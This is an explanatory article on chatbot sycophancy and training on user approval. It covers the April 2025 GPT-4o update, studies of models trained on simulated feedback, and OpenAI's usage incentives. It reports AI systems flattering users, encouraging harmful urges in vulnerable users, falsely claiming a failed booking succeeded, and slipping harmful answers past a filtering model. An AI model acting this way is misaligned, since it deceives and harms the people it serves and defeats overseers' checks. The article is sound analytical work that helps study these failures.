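Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT can count what users like, much as platforms do when they rank posts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used clicks on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in training. The user's approval is a proxy for the intended goal, an answer that helps the user. But users may approve of answers that don't help them. For example, someone who asks whether to give up a steady job to sell candles may prefer to hear yes when the honest answer is no.

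Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### From choosing posts to writing answers

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a program rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, as Facebook did with likes and comments.

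A feed can only show posts that somebody has written, so a heavy weight on comments would do much less harm if no publisher wrote bait. Because a chatbot writes its own answers, training can create the bait as well as reward it. Suppose one in a hundred answers about the candle business is gushing, and users approve of it more often than of the others. Training makes gushing answers slightly more common, so there are more of them to reward in the next round. This can happen without anyone noticing the gap between approval and good advice or wanting to profit from it.

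Backstrom's premise that someone or something will find the gaps in a metric holds for chatbots even without troll farms, because the training process finds them. The developer has to change the model itself, since an integrity team has no page to demote or account to ban.

A chatbot's answer is also private, so the user may be the only person who could notice a mistake in it. A misleading public post can reach thousands of readers, some of whom may point out the mistake in the comments.

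### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in newer data. Each change looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

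Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher total as long as approval gets less than a third of the weight. If two changes each shift 20% of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both.

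Before the launch, OpenAI A/B tested the model with a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. The results were good, which is unsurprising because the test partly measured the same clicks that the training had just rewarded. OpenAI's other tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

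Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the measured approval of users over the impressions of a few testers.

By Sunday 27 April the company had realised that this was a mistake. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

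In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In a later, more detailed account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testing more influence, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good.

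This last commitment is nearly the reverse of Facebook's position in 2020, when a proposed safeguard couldn't launch if it materially reduced MSI. Outsiders can't easily tell how OpenAI applies the commitment, though, because the company makes those decisions internally.

The withdrawn update was only part of the problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o could not have removed whatever was producing those conversations.

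Training on user feedback had significantly raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, according to a news article reposted by Low (2025). One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. So the update might also have passed a longer A/B test that tracked return visits.

Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, and some of them protested that its replacement was cold. Their loyalty is evidence of what they wanted, but it doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

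### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training on approval could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model on this feedback and repeated the process.

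| Conversation | What tended to win approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Supporting the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful | Getting the user to try it, since simulated users then enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
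| A user asks a political question | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds. But the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and they concede that the third set-up was unrealistic. Many real people would give a thumbs-down to a therapist who recommended drugs.

They therefore repeated the therapy experiment but made only a few of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users were described in ways that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result was the same without those cues, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

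A calculation shows why training leads to this. The approval rates are invented.

| How the model answers | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankly with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Harmfully with everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Harmfully with gameable users only | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Targeting raises the average by only 1.2 percentage points compared with frankness, but training reinforces whatever raises the average. A developer who tracked only that average would think the product had improved slightly.

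The share of people at risk in real life may be much lower than 2%. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as the gameable share shrank, but each of these groups is less than a tenth of that 2%. They also differ from gameable users, since a person in a crisis may reject harmful advice and a healthy person may reward praise for a bad business plan.

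The booking experiment depends much less on users being vulnerable, because none of them could see that the tool had failed. Even a careful user would have thanked the chatbot for a ticket it had not booked.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They found similar effects in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the first model.

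### Remedies that partly failed

The researchers first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful. But it did better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers then had a second language model read each conversation and discard the harmful ones before training, much as an integrity team removes bait before it earns any reward. This often helped. In the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets but learned to talk people out of their trips instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The second model was worse at detecting this, and users didn't find out that the booking had failed.

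In the therapy and political conversations, the filter detected most of the harmful answers, but the model learned to produce them anyway. It learned from borderline answers that the filter let through. Facebook had a similar problem with borderline posts.

Ordinary tests often missed the damage. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added in 2025 should catch a model that flatters everybody, as the April update did, but could miss one that flatters only a few users unless the tests include conversations with similar users.

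### Models trained to win an audience

Sellers, politicians and publishers could also go beyond mass-producing posts with AI and train models on approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' reasons.

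The table gives the results of the second method. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. Another language model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Audience | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
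| Customers | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Voters | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Voters | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media users | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media users | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist rhetoric, such as attacks on the "radical progressive left", also rose by two or three percentage points in the campaign statements.

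The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misleading pitches by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures also come from two different models. Misleading pitches were rare to begin with, so the 14% rise amounts to about three more in every thousand. The increase for Qwen on social media is much more worrying, at about 31 more in every thousand posts.

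El and Zou also tried simulated readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of by a biography. The trained models again won more often, and populism and misleading sales pitches again increased. But false claims to voters didn't increase on average, and only one of the four trained models made more false claims on social media. So training for approval can encourage falsehood, but how much depends on the model and the audience.

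Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This is stronger evidence that the training increases approval than that it causes harm, because real customers can look up whether a case is silicone and leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real feedback might penalise fabrication in a way that simulated feedback can't.

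### How much chatbots flatter in 2026

Published tests lag behind current models. In March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Science* on 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They gave the models real requests for personal advice and compared the answers with people's. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), reports that people approved of the user's behaviour in 39% of cases and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often, which would make the models' average 88%. English-language reports describe the gap as "49% more often", which would make the average 58%. Lee prefers the percentage-point reading because one model reached 94%, which makes that reading more likely but doesn't prove it.

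The researchers also used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose stories where most commenters had said yes, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one example from 24 Chasa's *Проучване* ("Study"), someone who couldn't find a bin in a park tied a bag of rubbish to a branch. Most people disapproved, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

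Chatbots objected to users much more often in a newer test. Researchers in Würzburg, Germany, wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it is all right. According to BNT's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* ("When AI agrees with us even when we are wrong"), the chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten. They agreed more often in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. This doesn't show that chatbots have improved since the Stanford study, because the questions were different and the models were at least a year old.

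The evidence on newer models is mostly informal. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter her and found that it usually pushed back, though the openings of its replies shifted slightly towards her view. When she said that social media had made people happier, it agreed with "part of that", and when she said the opposite, it replied, "Broadly, yes." The big developers now measure sycophancy themselves, and BNT reports that Google's newest Gemini model still misses the company's own target.

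### Return visits, usage targets and advertising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how often they return, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful.

There is a good case for judging a chatbot by whether people return rather than by how long they stay. Someone who needs a blood test explained may be finished in two minutes, so a longer visit could mean that the explanation was bad. If the person comes back next week with a question about their boss, the first answer probably helped. Opening an app is also usually a more considered choice than staying on it, as in the potato-chip model, where the user's reflective self decides whether to visit. Many people pay for ChatGPT and can cancel if it no longer seems worth the money. OpenAI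 has also introduced features that could reduce use, such as reminders to take a break.

But people return to what they believe is useful. In the Stanford study's experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that judged its chatbot by return visits would count such bad advice as a success.

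Heavy use isn't necessarily a good sign. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, although lonely or troubled people may use it more.

Return visits are probably a better guide to a chatbot's quality when users can check the result. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, and a traveller learns at the airport if the chatbot failed to book the ticket. But someone whose chatbot sided with them in a family quarrel may never find out that a sincere apology would have ended it.

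Usage targets make this problem more pressing. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. He told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Such targets give staff a reason to prefer changes that bring people back, though they don't prove that anyone made the model more flattering to meet them.

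OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised that the ads wouldn't influence answers and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Reece, a software developer and blogger, replied that a company making money from ads will find it hard not to optimise for more of them.

OpenAI's promises don't cover return visits, which also create chances to show ads. The company could keep every advertiser away from its answers and ignore how long people stay, and still earn more from a chatbot that flatters them into coming back each day. To check whether this is happening, it could ask a random sample of users, a month after they sought advice, whether they followed it and how things turned out. If the versions of ChatGPT that bring people back most often also led to more regrets, return visits would be a poor measure of usefulness.
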